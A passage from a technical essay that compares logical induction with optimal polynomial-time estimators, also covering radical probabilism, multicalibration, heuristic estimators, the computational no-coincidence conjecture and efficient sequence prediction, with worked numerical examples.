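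Garber's approach also faces an objection that no theory of logical learning can answer alone. Physicists today know both the drift in Mercury's orbit and its derivation from Einstein's equations, so E and L both have probability 1, and conditioning on either can't raise the theory's probability. Physicists still count the drift as evidence for the theory. Learning L may explain why confidence rose in 1915, but it doesn't explain this continuing support. Colin Howson proposed asking how probable the drift would be for someone who didn't already know of it. Critics answered that there is often no definite fact about what a person would have believed without a piece of knowledge, particularly when that knowledge shaped the theory. A logical inductor doesn't settle this either, because its past prices only record the probabilities it assigned before a discovery, and the objection concerns those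 it would assign now if the discovery hadn't been made.

### Radical probabilism

Richard Jeffrey used the name "radical probabilism" for the view that rational changes of belief need not start from anything the person becomes certain of. His standard example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. The glimpse makes it 70% likely that the cloth is green, but there is no sentence describing the glimpse that the observer has learned for certain. Jeffrey's rule spreads such a change through the other beliefs:

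new Pr(A) = Pr(A given green) × 0.7 + Pr(A given not green) × 0.3.

If A has probability 40% given green and 80% given any other colour, its new probability is 52%. Jeffrey's rule keeps these conditional probabilities fixed, but thinking can change them as well. Someone who discovers that a theory implies an observation raises the probability of the observation given the theory to 1, so logical learning departs further from Bayes than Jeffrey's rule does.

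Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* (2020) takes up Jeffrey's view and presents logical inductors as reasoners that fit it. The essay centers on the standard betting argument for conditioning, which David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose a person gives E a probability of 50% and A given E a probability of 60%, but plans to move A to 40% on learning E. A bookie sells them a $1 bet on A for 60 cents, to be refunded if E is false. If E is true, the bookie buys the bet back for 40 cents and is 20 cents ahead. The bookie also bets 10 cents against E at even odds, and so makes 10 cents whether or not E is true.

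The argument works only if the bookie knows the plan beforehand. A person who doesn't know how they will react to a glimpse, or to an hour's thought, has no fixed plan for a bookie to exploit. A trader can still exploit predictable changes in belief, however. If I price A at 50 cents and expect to price it at 60 cents tomorrow, a trader can profit from the difference without knowing how I will arrive at the new price. Demski therefore requires current beliefs to match expected future beliefs, but doesn't require every change to be a case of conditioning. Logical inductors satisfy a form of the first requirement called "no expected net update".

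A Bayesian can object that the glimpse of the cloth is no exception, because it could be conditioning on a very detailed description of the experience. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed in 1982 that a change from one probability distribution to another on a countable set of possibilities counts as conditioning within some larger set, provided that no possibility's probability grows by more than a fixed factor. For the cloth this seems a fair reply, though it describes the change only after it has happened and doesn't help anyone decide how to react. The reply doesn't work for changes that come from thinking. Conditioning always turns one coherent distribution into another, and a bounded reasoner that prices a theorem at 10 cents today does not have a coherent distribution over the possibilities its theory leaves open. Enlarging that set can't make the reasoner's next correction an instance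 of Bayes' theorem, because the theorem it priced would still be true in every possibility.

The more serious difficulty is that the remaining rule forbids very little. Conditioning gives one correct response to each piece of evidence, so a Bayesian can call a particular update a mistake. The logical induction criterion permits any finite series of changes, however wild, if the prices recover afterwards. A radical probabilist who used it as the only standard of rational change could criticise a pattern of updating that continues forever, but not any single update.

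## Later accounts of efficient estimation

Kosoy and Appel call an efficient program an optimal polynomial-time estimator if no other efficient program has a mean squared error lower by more than an amount that shrinks to zero as the questions grow. They also define an F♯-optimal estimator, an efficient program whose errors are almost uncorrelated with the output of every efficient program. A program that meets this condition is also optimal, because the difference between its estimates and those of a more accurate rival would be correlated with its errors. By 2009, seven years before Kosoy and Appel's paper, complexity theorists were using a version of this condition that tests the errors against a fixed set of programs. A good estimator always exists for that version, and the proof is short. Other researchers have since asked what to estimate in the light of particular arguments, but nobody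 has yet found a satisfactory estimator for that problem. Researchers have also asked what to expect next in a sequence, but the most general theorem on this depends on an assumption that most cryptographers believe is false.

### Passing a fixed set of tests

Let f(x) be the true answer to question x, as a number from 0 to 1. A test is a function t that gives each question a number from −1 to 1. An estimator P passes the test with tolerance ε if

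|E[(f(x) − P(x)) × t(x)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over some distribution of questions. Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009) that for any set of tests and any f, however hard f is to compute, some estimator passes all the tests and is not much more complex than they are. Complexity theorists call this a regularity lemma. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) traces the name to theorems in combinatorics which show that a simple graph can stand in for any graph, however complicated, without a certain class of tests noticing.

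The proof builds the estimator by correcting its mistakes.

1. Start with P(x) = ½ for every question. If P passes every test, stop.
2. Otherwise, for some test t or its negative, E[(f − P) × t] is greater than ε. Replace P with P + εt.
3. The squared error falls by 2ε × E[(f − P) × t] − ε² × E[t²]. The first term is more than 2ε², and the second is at most ε² because t² is never above 1. The fall is therefore more than ε².
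4. Raise any value of P below 0 to 0, and lower any value above 1 to 1. This can only bring P closer to f. Then check the tests again.

The squared error is at most 1 at the start and can't go below zero, so there are at most 1/ε² corrections, which is 100 for ε = 0.1. (An estimator that starts at ½ is never off by more than ½, so its squared error starts at ¼ or less and 25 corrections are enough.)

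Adding exactly εt keeps the proof simple, but another multiple of t may do better. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best multiple is E[(f − P) × t] / E[t²]. In the licence plate example from the first section, suppose an estimator gives every number near 7.6 million a 6.3% chance of being prime, and t is 1 for numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and 0 for all others. About 4/15 of the numbers have t = 1, and 23.7% of those are prime, so the average in the test is 4/15 × (0.237 − 0.063), or about 0.046. The estimator therefore fails at a tolerance of 0.04. The best multiple is 0.046 ÷ 4/15, or about 0.174, which raises the estimate for these numbers to 23.7%. Correcting for a second test, which picks out the remaining numbers, lowers their estimate to zero. Together, the two corrections reduce the squared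 error from 0.059 to 0.048, as the three trial divisions did before.

F♯-optimality is the same inequality, with every efficient program as a test and a tolerance that shrinks to zero as the problems grow. This connection is mathematical, not a documented influence. Christiano and colleagues' 2024 paper, for example, uses the same condition and discusses logical induction as related work, but that discussion does not cover Kosoy and Appel.

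The main difference is how complex the estimator may be. Computing the corrected P means running every test used in its corrections, so with ε = 0.1 it can take about 100 times as long as the slowest test. A program with enough time to run P might still find a pattern in its errors. F♯-optimality rules this out, because the estimator is itself an efficient program that any other efficient program may run. The proof above doesn't carry over directly to F♯-optimality, because the number of corrections grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks, and each one may add a test whose running time is a higher power of the problem size. The proof also shows that a failed test exists without giving a way to find it.

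### Calibrated groups and convincing outcomes

Researchers in algorithmic fairness reached similar conditions while addressing a practical concern. A model that predicts illness may be right on average over all patients but badly wrong about one group. An estimator is multiaccurate if its average error is small within every group in some large collection, so the groups serve as tests.

This still allows some errors. Suppose half of a group's members have an estimate of 20% and the other half 80%, when the true frequency in both halves is 50%. The group's average estimate is correct, but anyone who relies on the individual estimates will be misled. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three co-authors defined a stronger condition, multicalibration, in 2018. It requires that, for each group and each value v, the members with estimate v have a true frequency close to v, except possibly in very small sets.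 Their construction corrects the estimate on any set that violates the condition. Each correction lowers the squared error by at least a fixed amount, so, as before, the process eventually ends.

In the example, the test t(x) = P(x) − ½ detects the error. For the members estimated at 20%, f − P averages 0.3 and t is −0.3. For those estimated at 80%, the signs are reversed. The product averages −0.09 in both groups, so the estimator fails at any tolerance below 0.09. Multicalibration therefore extends multiaccuracy by allowing the tests to depend on the estimate.

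*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) states the requirement in cryptographic terms. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes the simplest version, in which a program called a distinguisher receives a question x and an outcome o, which is 1 or 0. The outcome is either real, drawn from the true probability, or simulated by a coin weighted by the estimate P(x). The estimator is outcome indistinguishable if every distinguisher in a chosen class accepts real and simulated pairs with probabilities that differ by at most ε. For a question that logic settles, the real outcome is the answer. For example, a distinguisher might receive a licence plate number with the label "prime" and have to judge whether the label came from a primality test or a weighted coin.

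Let d(x, o) be the chance that the distinguisher accepts the pair. The two chances of accepting then differ by

E[(f(x) − P(x)) × (d(x, 1) − d(x, 0))].

The second bracket is a number from −1 to 1 that depends only on x, so it is a test in the earlier sense. An estimator that passes all such tests fools all the distinguishers, and the proof with at most 100 corrections also applies here.

Dwork and colleagues also consider distinguishers that have more access to the estimator and can see P(x), ask for estimates on other inputs, or read the estimator's code. The researchers construct suitable estimators for every level of access and prove lower bounds on the estimator's complexity for the stricter levels. Distinguishers that can read the code come closest to the programs in Kosoy and Appel's definition, but their class is still fixed before the estimator is built.

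### Estimates from supplied arguments

All these conditions require a population of questions over which to average errors. Mathematicians also estimate single quantities, using arguments that fall short of proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether such arguments could have rules as exact as those for proofs.

Their main example is the number of twin primes. If we know nothing about how the primality of x and x + 2 is related, we can presume that the two are independent. The chance that both are prime is then about 1/(ln x)², the square of the chance for one number near x. Adding this up for every x to a million predicts about 6,250 pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles the estimate. A prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so x + 2 is not divisible by 3 half the time, compared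 with two thirds of the time for an arbitrary number. This multiplies the estimate by ½ ÷ ⅔ = ¾. The same calculation for 5 gives a factor of 15/16. With all primes included, the overall factor is about 1.32 and the estimate is about 8,250 pairs. The actual number is 8,169.

The same presumption, applied to x and x + 1, also predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million and, with probability 1, infinitely many in total. But there is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The probabilities in such an argument allow for chance but not for a relation that nobody has noticed yet, so even an estimate of 100% remains open to revision.

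A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical program G that receives a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). Like a proof checker, it does not search for arguments itself, but unlike a proof checker, it always returns a best guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties it should have. For example, the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates, irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and the estimate should not be negative if Π includes a proof that Y is at least zero. They know of no estimator with all six properties.

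Their best attempt uses the correlations established by the arguments and sets all others to zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the arguments establish a correlation of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. If no argument covers X and Z, the method sets their correlation to zero. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square cannot be negative. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing correlation would give a sensible estimate of 0.42. The researchers do not know an efficient way to make such guesses when the relations involve many quantities at once.

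### Unpredictable errors and selected arguments

The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues adds the principle that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Without any arguments, the estimate is 4.5 for each digit and 90 for the sum. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the sum's estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

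The property they call iterated estimation is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π includes all of Π′.

Given only the first proof, the estimator should predict that its estimate after both proofs will be 90.5. That later estimate will be 90, but the first proof gives no reason to predict a fall. Logical inductors have a similar property over time, called "no expected net update". The property may be too easy for a heuristic estimator to satisfy, because a program could recognise expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and return its current estimate of Y without being any better at other estimates.

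Someone who chooses which arguments a good estimator receives can mislead it. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. Proofs of just these nine move the estimate to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, further from the true value of 78 than the starting estimate of 90. Proofs of only the other eleven digits, which add up to 18, would give 58.5. Every proof is valid, and the estimator handles each one correctly. Christiano and colleagues accept in their 2022 paper that someone looking for misleading arguments will usually find them, and that unbiased searches will also make some estimates worse by chance. Their more limited goal is that an argument as convincing as the one about twin primes should have a formal version that keeps the estimate close to its value whatever other arguments an opponent adds.

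The 2024 paper also examines a condition that doesn't involve the estimator's estimates of its own outputs. This condition, again multiaccuracy, requires the estimator's errors over a given distribution of expressions to be uncorrelated with a chosen set of simpler estimates. An obvious way to meet it is to combine the simpler estimates by linear regression, but this requires the correlations between them, which can be very hard to compute.

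The researchers demonstrate this for the average product of n jointly normal variables. The exact answer is a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into pairs, and 20 variables have 654,729,075 such pairings. An argument can specify a structured subset of pairings whose sum is easy to compute. Under the distribution they use, the correlation between two such partial sums depends on how many pairings the subsets share. The researchers show how to turn any logical formula of a standard kind into two subsets whose overlap equals the number of ways to make the formula true. Finding the regression weights is therefore at least as hard as counting those ways, a problem with no known efficient solution. A more complicated combination might avoid this difficulty, but they conjecture that no efficient one exists. In a second case, regression is feasible but sometimes gives negative estimates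 for obviously positive quantities. They conclude that accuracy over a distribution is unlikely to be the right definition.

An optimal estimator doesn't face the problem of selected arguments in this form, because it is defined by comparison with all efficient programs and nobody else decides which calculations it sees. But it needs a distribution of questions, and the theory doesn't specify how one new argument should change one estimate. Logical induction has a related gap. According to the 2022 paper, a logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture on noticing the argument above, although it would eventually learn to trust arguments of this kind if they kept leading to good predictions.

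### Coincidences and their reasons

Heuristic estimators are useful only if suitable arguments exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, there ought to be an explanation, even if it is not a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in early 2025, turns this idea into a conjecture about circuits.

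A reversible circuit is a network of logic gates that never gives the same output for two different inputs. For a reversible circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, P(C) is the claim that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 2^(−n) chance of giving such an output. For n = 10, we would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of finding none would be about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10^445. Some circuits do satisfy P(C), such as one that flips every bit, but its obvious structure explains why.

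The conjecture is that some polynomial-time program V, given a circuit and an advice string, meets two conditions:

- For every circuit that satisfies P(C), V accepts some advice string whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice string at all.

The advice works like a heuristic argument, so V has to accept some circuits that do not satisfy P(C). For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has about a 1/e (37%) chance of satisfying P(C), which is no longer an outrageous coincidence. V must accept this structure as a sufficient reason because some circuits that satisfy P(C) have it.

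Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a search problem of a very general kind has no solution, a short, efficiently checkable proof shows that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP, so the 1% of errors is important. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, with an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms of itself. A reply to that post points out that this has a limit because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size. If the verifier needed too little extra time to reduce its errors, it could avoid them altogether, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

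The Center expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, since nobody could rule out a circuit that satisfies P(C) by luck. Hilton, a co-author of the 2024 paper, adds that the principle doesn't require a reason for every coincidence. Ten bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen for no reason.

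The Center is interested in this problem because it hopes to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their internal structure. Its later post *Competing with sampling* reports that the Center took up a more concrete goal in 2025, which was to learn more about a network's outputs by analysing the network than by running it on random inputs. Sampling is hard to beat for estimating ordinary averages, but it works poorly for rare events. According to the 2022 paper, telling a probability of 2^(−256) from one of 2^(−512) would take about 2^256 samples, while an argument about the circuit can sometimes distinguish them quickly. Under the new goal, the Center compares methods by their results rather than by how they treat arguments, which also brings its work closer to Kosoy and Appel's.

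### Predicting sequences in polynomial time

No computer can run Solomonoff's ideal predictor, and in 1964 he suggested limiting the running time of the programs it considers. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the time-bounded version Kᵗ(x) considers only programs that finish within t steps. Kᵗ can be computed by trying every program, but this takes exponential time, and even computing it quickly would not obviously lead to a fast predictor.

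Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, show that it would. They assume that some randomised polynomial-time algorithm, given any string x of length n and any time limit t, outputs with high probability a number between K(x) and Kᵗ(x) + O(log n). From this they construct a single predictor, running in time polynomial in t, for all sequences that an unknown randomised program of s bits could generate in t steps. At all but a fraction δ of positions, the probability it assigns to any set of possible next symbols is within ε of the true probability given the earlier symbols.

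Such predictions can succeed because a predictor that averages over random programs, as Solomonoff's does, gives every sequence at least about 2^(−s) times its true probability. Its total loss over the sequence is therefore at most about s bits. If s is 1,000 and the sequence has a million symbols, the average loss is at most about 0.001 bits per symbol, and by a standard inequality the average distance from the true distribution is at most about 2%.

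Making this efficient is harder, because the predictor has to find random programs whose output agrees with the past. Hirahara and Nanashima divide the past into blocks and give the random programs every block but the latest as advice, so the programs only need to reproduce the latest block. If that block is 10 bits long, about one program in 2¹⁰ will match it by chance, up to a constant factor, so the predictor can keep sampling until one does. For longer blocks, the method needs the assumption about Kᵗ.

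One version of the theorem needs a number of symbols proportional to s/(ε²δ). With s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is a million times a constant. Any predictor, however slow, needs at least about a tenth as many, up to a constant factor. The first version requires the length of the sequence in advance, and its running time grows as t^(O(1/δ)). The version that is polynomial in every parameter needs far more symbols, on the order of s/(ε⁶δ⁵), or 10¹⁴ in this example, before factors that depend on symbol length.

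The assumption would follow from P = NP, and also from the weaker claim that NP problems are easy on average. But it implies that there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. If secure ciphers exist, a short program containing a secret key can print bits that no efficient program predicts better than a coin toss. The key fixes each bit, so the true distribution gives one value probability 1. A prediction of 50% is therefore off by ½ and fails Hirahara and Nanashima's standard. By Kosoy and Appel's standard, with the key drawn at random, 50% is an optimal estimate, because no efficient program does appreciably better.

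Hirahara and Nanashima also prove a theorem about prequential compression of bit sequences that needs no unproven assumption. In prequential compression, an encoder cuts the sequence into blocks of fixed length and encodes each block using the ones before it. A family of distributions is compressible in this way if, for every ε > 0, some polynomial time limit and block length bring the expected length of the code for N bits to within εN of the entropy, the minimum for any code. The theorem states that this holds exactly when, for every constant ε > 0, some efficient program predicts the next bit to within ε at all but a fraction ε of positions. Hirahara and Nanashima also describe an explicit set of predictors, one for each accuracy and each exponent c in the time limit. If any efficient program can predict a family of sequences in this way, one of these predictors can too, for some value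 of c.

Nobody has to design a predictor for each new source, but the theorem doesn't specify how large c must be, and the researchers warn that the constants hidden in the running time may make the method too slow in practice. The optimality guarantee also applies only when some efficient program meets the standard. No efficient program does so for the output of a secure cipher, so the guarantee doesn't cover these predictors there, whereas Kosoy and Appel's definition still distinguishes a good estimate from a bad one.

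## The same questions put to both frameworks

Both frameworks compare a reasoner with every efficient program, and the table shows the terms of each comparison. In the table, "advice" means a short string that a program receives without computing it and that depends only on the size of the question.

| | Logical inductor | Optimal polynomial-time estimator |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a probability | Every sentence of a formal language, on every day | Every question in one chosen class, each with a definite answer |
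| What counts as doing well | No trader makes unlimited profit at limited risk | No rival's mean squared error is lower by more than a small amount |
| Whom the reasoner must match | Polynomial-time traders that can react to its prices | Polynomial-time programs, which may use random bits and, in some versions, advice |
| Where feedback comes from | Theorems that the deductive process releases | Nowhere in the definition, though constructions use advice or solved examples |
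| What grows in the limit | The day number, and with it the computing time and the list of theorems | The size of the questions and, in some versions, the computing time |
| What the reasoner costs | More than polynomial time | Polynomial time, though the advice may be impossible to compute |

### A bit that no efficient program can predict

Suppose f is a one-way function that never gives the same output for two different inputs. A program receives only f(x) and y, where x and y are random k-bit strings, and must decide whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd. If x is 1011 and y is 0110, there is one such position, so the answer is yes. A program that could recover x could answer immediately. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that no efficient program guesses the answer correctly noticeably more than half the time.

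Kosoy and Appel prove that a program that always answers ½ is an optimal estimator for this problem. Its squared error is ¼ on every question. Suppose another program had a mean squared error of 0.24. Answering each question by flipping a coin weighted by that program's estimate would then give the wrong answer at most √0.24, or 49%, of the time. Goldreich and Levin's theorem rules out a lasting advantage of that size over random guessing. The same argument rules out smaller advantages, unless they shrink faster than every power of 1/k.

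The test is more complicated for a logical inductor, which needs a list of sentences instead of random draws. If the program that lists the sentences chose x and then computed f(x), it would already have the answer. A trader could copy that program, so the price would approach zero or a dollar. The program therefore has to write down an output z without having the x that produces it. Suppose f permutes the n-bit strings, so that each z comes from exactly one x, and let the nth sentence concern strings of n bits. Writing the sentence is quick, and a search through the 2ⁿ candidates for x settles it.

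The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies would put the day-n price near 50 cents if these sentences looked random to every efficient program that can read the market's prices. Cryptography doesn't guarantee that. A one-way function is hard to reverse on random inputs, but it might be easy to reverse on a fixed list with one string of each length. A more serious problem is that the prices may reveal information about the answer. By day n, a market that checks proofs in the obvious way has used at least 100ⁿ steps. For n = 40 that is 10⁸⁰ steps, while finding x takes at most about a trillion trials. If the prices reflect the answer even slightly, a program that reads them can tell which sentences are more likely to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues informally describe the condition as randomness to all reasoners with the inductor's own running time. The bit doesn't meet that condition, because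 a reasoner with 100ⁿ steps can find it in 2ⁿ trials.

Some logical inductors get this bit right. The algorithm works for any list of traders that a program can produce, so it can run with traders that take exponential time. None of these traders can exploit the resulting market, and they include every polynomial-time trader, so the market is still a logical inductor in the ordinary sense. One of the exponential-time traders finds x by search and buys whichever of the sentence and its negation is true. The price of each day's sentence therefore approaches that sentence's truth value over time.

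The logical induction criterion thus permits near-certainty about the hard bit, which is reasonable if the reasoner has time to find x. Without that time, the right answer is ½. Only the optimal estimator is guaranteed to give this answer, because its definition sets the same time limit for it as for the estimators it is compared with.

### One question for each size

The digits of π cause the opposite problem. Suppose the only question of each size k is whether digit number Ack(k, k) of π is a 7. A logical inductor's price for the kth question on day k approaches 10 cents if these digits look random to programs that read its prices, but the corresponding estimator, which always answers 10%, is not optimal.

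An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as every competing estimator at every large size. One competitor always outputs 0 and another always outputs 1. At each size one of them is exactly right, so the optimal estimator's error must shrink to zero. A constant estimate of 10% doesn't meet this requirement, because its squared error stays at 0.01 when the digit isn't a 7 and 0.81 when it is.

This argument applies to any yes-or-no problem with one answer for each size. An optimal estimator that uses no advice would have to be almost perfect, so if no efficient program can answer the questions, no such estimator exists. Kosoy and Appel also prove a version for a looser notion of small error, which averages over the computing time allowed. In that version, under mild conditions, an optimal estimator without advice would yield a randomised algorithm that is right at least two thirds of the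 time and takes only slightly more than polynomial time. One bit of advice for each size avoids the problem, because that bit can be the answer. Some of Kosoy and Appel's estimators learn from solved examples instead of advice, but that doesn't help here, because the only example of size k is the question itself.

A logical inductor avoids this problem because a trader's gains and losses add up across days. The trader that buys every sentence corresponds to the rival estimator that always answers 1. If 100 of 1,000 sentences are true and each sentence costs 10 cents, this trader spends $100 and gets $100 back. The rival estimator gets full credit at the 100 sizes where it is right, and its mistakes at the other 900 don't reduce that credit. The inductor also uses each proof when it prices later sentences, whereas the definition of an optimal estimator doesn't connect the answers at different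 sizes.

To get 10% from an optimal estimator, one has to ask about a population of digits at each size k, such as whether the digit at a random k-digit position in π is a seven. If a tenth of those digits are sevens, always answering 0 has a mean squared error of 0.10, and always answering 10% has an error of 0.09. The 10% answer is optimal if no efficient program does noticeably better, but nobody has proved that none does.

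### Which statements deserve a probability

Kosoy and Appel compare three claims:

- 7614829 is prime.
- There are no odd perfect numbers, which are odd numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors.
- No infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. This is the continuum hypothesis.

Unlike a bet on the first claim, a bet on the second has no known deadline. A proof could settle it, but nobody knows in advance whether one exists or how long it would take to find. Kosoy and Appel add that anyone who lets a proof settle the bet must be completely certain that the underlying theory is consistent. They suggest that mathematicians know this only from experience, especially for abstract theories such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A bet on the continuum hypothesis is even harder to settle, because nobody can check the hypothesis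 or its negation directly, and ZFC neither proves nor refutes it. Kosoy and Appel grant that probabilities for every sentence would have much broader uses than most of their own examples, but they find it far less clear that the second and third claims have meaningful probabilities.

The point about consistency also applies to logical induction, whose theorems assume a consistent theory. If the deductive process ever produced both a sentence and its negation, no world would be plausible from then on. The traders' holdings would then have no further plausible values, so no trader could exploit the market, and any prices would satisfy the logical induction criterion.

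The argument about settlement is weaker against logical induction, because traders can profit from combinations of shares even if the shares never pay out. In the limit, their trades make the prices of the continuum hypothesis and its negation add up to a dollar, and keep the hypothesis from being priced above anything it implies.

But only the combination has a definite value in these trades, so the trades fix only how prices relate to one another. For the continuum hypothesis alone, the theorems put the limiting price strictly between zero and a dollar, with a lower bound that depends on the sentence's length, but they give no reason to prefer 30% to 60%. The arbitrage argument therefore justifies constraints on the probabilities of undecidable sentences, but it doesn't resolve Kosoy and Appel's doubt about the individual numbers.

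### Doubt with and without a procedure

A related distinction is whether the reasoner knows a procedure that is sure to settle the question. Someone who wonders whether a large number is the product of two primes knows such a procedure but lacks the time to run it. For the twin prime conjecture, no such procedure is known. On a narrow usage, only uncertainty about the large number is logical uncertainty, and uncertainty about the conjecture is called mathematical uncertainty. On the broader usage, the conjecture also counts as a case of logical uncertainty if the accepted axioms decide it, but nobody knows whether they do.

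Coherence rules out narrow logical uncertainty but allows some mathematical uncertainty, since an undecidable sentence can have an intermediate probability. However, a coherent reasoner can't use verified cases of a conjecture as evidence for it, though such evidence is important. Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, which makes many people more inclined to believe it. A coherent distribution already assigns each of those cases probability 1, so conditioning on them doesn't change the conjecture's probability.

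There is a case for dropping mathematical uncertainty altogether. An eavesdropper who intercepts a message typically has a method that would decrypt it in exponential time, and is uncertain only because the method takes too long to run. The cipher's designer might ask whether any efficient attack exists for keys of every length, and standard axioms may not settle that question. But the cipher's users only need to know whether some attack program below a given length breaks keys of the size they use within, say, a century of computing, which an enormous but finite search would answer.

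One could restrict a logical inductor's market so that trading in a sentence opens only after the deductive process has proved that some procedure settles it. Many of the learning theorems concern decidable sentences anyway. The restriction wouldn't by itself make prices converge faster, but it might allow better guarantees. The proof that no computable function bounds the wait for a good price relies on distinguishing theorems from all other sentences, including undecidable ones, so it doesn't apply directly to a market that excludes undecidable sentences.

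One objection is that general claims help to answer particular ones. A program could find the first digit of the number of ways to arrange 100 objects by counting the arrangements one by one, but this would take about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ steps. The rule that n objects have n! arrangements gives the digit, 9, almost immediately. The example shows that a good reasoner must use general claims, but it does not show that the reasoner must assign them probabilities. In logical induction, a trader can apply the rule to each case without the market ever pricing the rule itself.

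### A single question today

Suppose you have a few seconds to say how likely it is that 7614829 is prime. An optimal estimator's guarantee concerns the average over all questions of a given size. There are nine million seven-digit numbers, so changing the estimate for one of them from 24% to 99% changes the mean squared error by less than one nine-millionth. Kosoy and Appel prove that any two F♯-optimal estimators for the same problem agree closely on average once the questions are large, but the two can still give very different probabilities for this number.

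Kosoy and Appel also prove a calibration theorem, which gives a weaker guarantee for smaller groups of questions. Suppose an estimator gives values between a and b to a fraction α of the questions. Given enough advice, the true frequency in that group lies between a and b, up to a margin of √(ε/α), where ε is an error that becomes small as the questions grow. If ε were one in a million and the group made up 1% of the questions, the margin would be one percentage point. For a group of one number in nine million, the margin would be 3, which excludes nothing because probabilities only run from 0 to 1. The theory also doesn't determine ε for seven-digit numbers.

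The choice of population also matters. The number on the plate has seven digits, is odd and ends in 9, and each description suggests a different average. Kosoy and Appel show that, with enough advice, an optimal estimator remains optimal when an efficient program gives some questions more weight than others. The permitted error grows as the favoured questions become rarer, so the result helps with odd numbers but not with one particular plate.

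A logical inductor doesn't require anyone to choose a population, because each sentence belongs to many lists at once. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of "prg(32) = 17", where prg is a program that takes a long time to run. This sentence belongs to both the list of claims that prg(n) = 17 and the list of claims that prg(32) = n, and traders can look for patterns in either list. They argue from such lists that the price eventually becomes reasonable, "hopefully" before the market can simply run prg on 32. But each guarantee starts to hold on an unknown day, and the market would still meet the logical induction criterion if every price on day 32 were replaced with nonsense. The price of a decidable sentence converges to zero or a dollar, but this may happen only after the deductive process has settled the sentence.

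Neither framework lets us confirm that 24% is the right estimate for this number, or show that 30% would have been wrong. At a finite size, we can check which of two methods has the lower average error on numbers near this one.

### Whether either framework implies the other

An optimal estimator runs in polynomial time, but a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic cannot. No program is both, so neither definition implies the other.

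Even ignoring running time, a logical inductor can be inaccurate on a random question. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, and a trader limited to n³ steps can name at most 125,000 of them on day 50. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives positive prices to only finitely many sentences each day, and these need not include sentences that no trader mentions. If it priced nearly all the questions about 50-bit strings at zero and half the answers were yes, its mean squared error would be about ½, compared with ¼ for always answering ½. A list of all strings in order, one a day, would reach the 50-bit strings only around day 10¹⁵, and by then a polynomial-time trader would have enough steps to search through all of them.

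An optimal estimator can in turn fail the betting test, because it only has to be accurate on average, so it can give bad answers forever to a list with one question of each size.

F♯-optimality is the version of optimality closest to the definition of logical induction. Suppose a trader sees a question x and the estimate P(x), and buys S shares at that price, where a negative S means a sale. If f(x) is the true answer, the trader's average profit is E[(f(x) − P(x)) × S], and F♯-optimality requires this average to become small. Kosoy and Appel describe the condition as a game against an adversary that can see the estimates, and call the estimators that satisfy it inexploitable. They average the profit over the questions of one size, while Garrabrant and colleagues add it up over days and limit the trader's risk. The adversary in the F♯ game may also switch abruptly from buying to selling,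 which does no harm because f is fixed in advance, whereas a logical inductor has to price sentences whose truth depends on the price it chooses.

The two groups worked at the same time and in contact, but they discuss little of each other's results in their papers. In the 2019 revision of their paper, Kosoy and Appel thank Scott Garrabrant for discussions and cite his 2015 algorithm among several proposals for giving probabilities to sentences, but they don't cite the logical induction criterion. They judge those proposals to be either much further from realistic algorithms or supported by much weaker properties. Logical induction has stronger properties, but it could still be criticized as unrealistic because of the computation it requires. Kosoy and Appel's own estimators for arbitrary problems depend on advice that may be uncomputable, though they consider these estimators "semi-realistic"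 because the programs run quickly once they have the advice.

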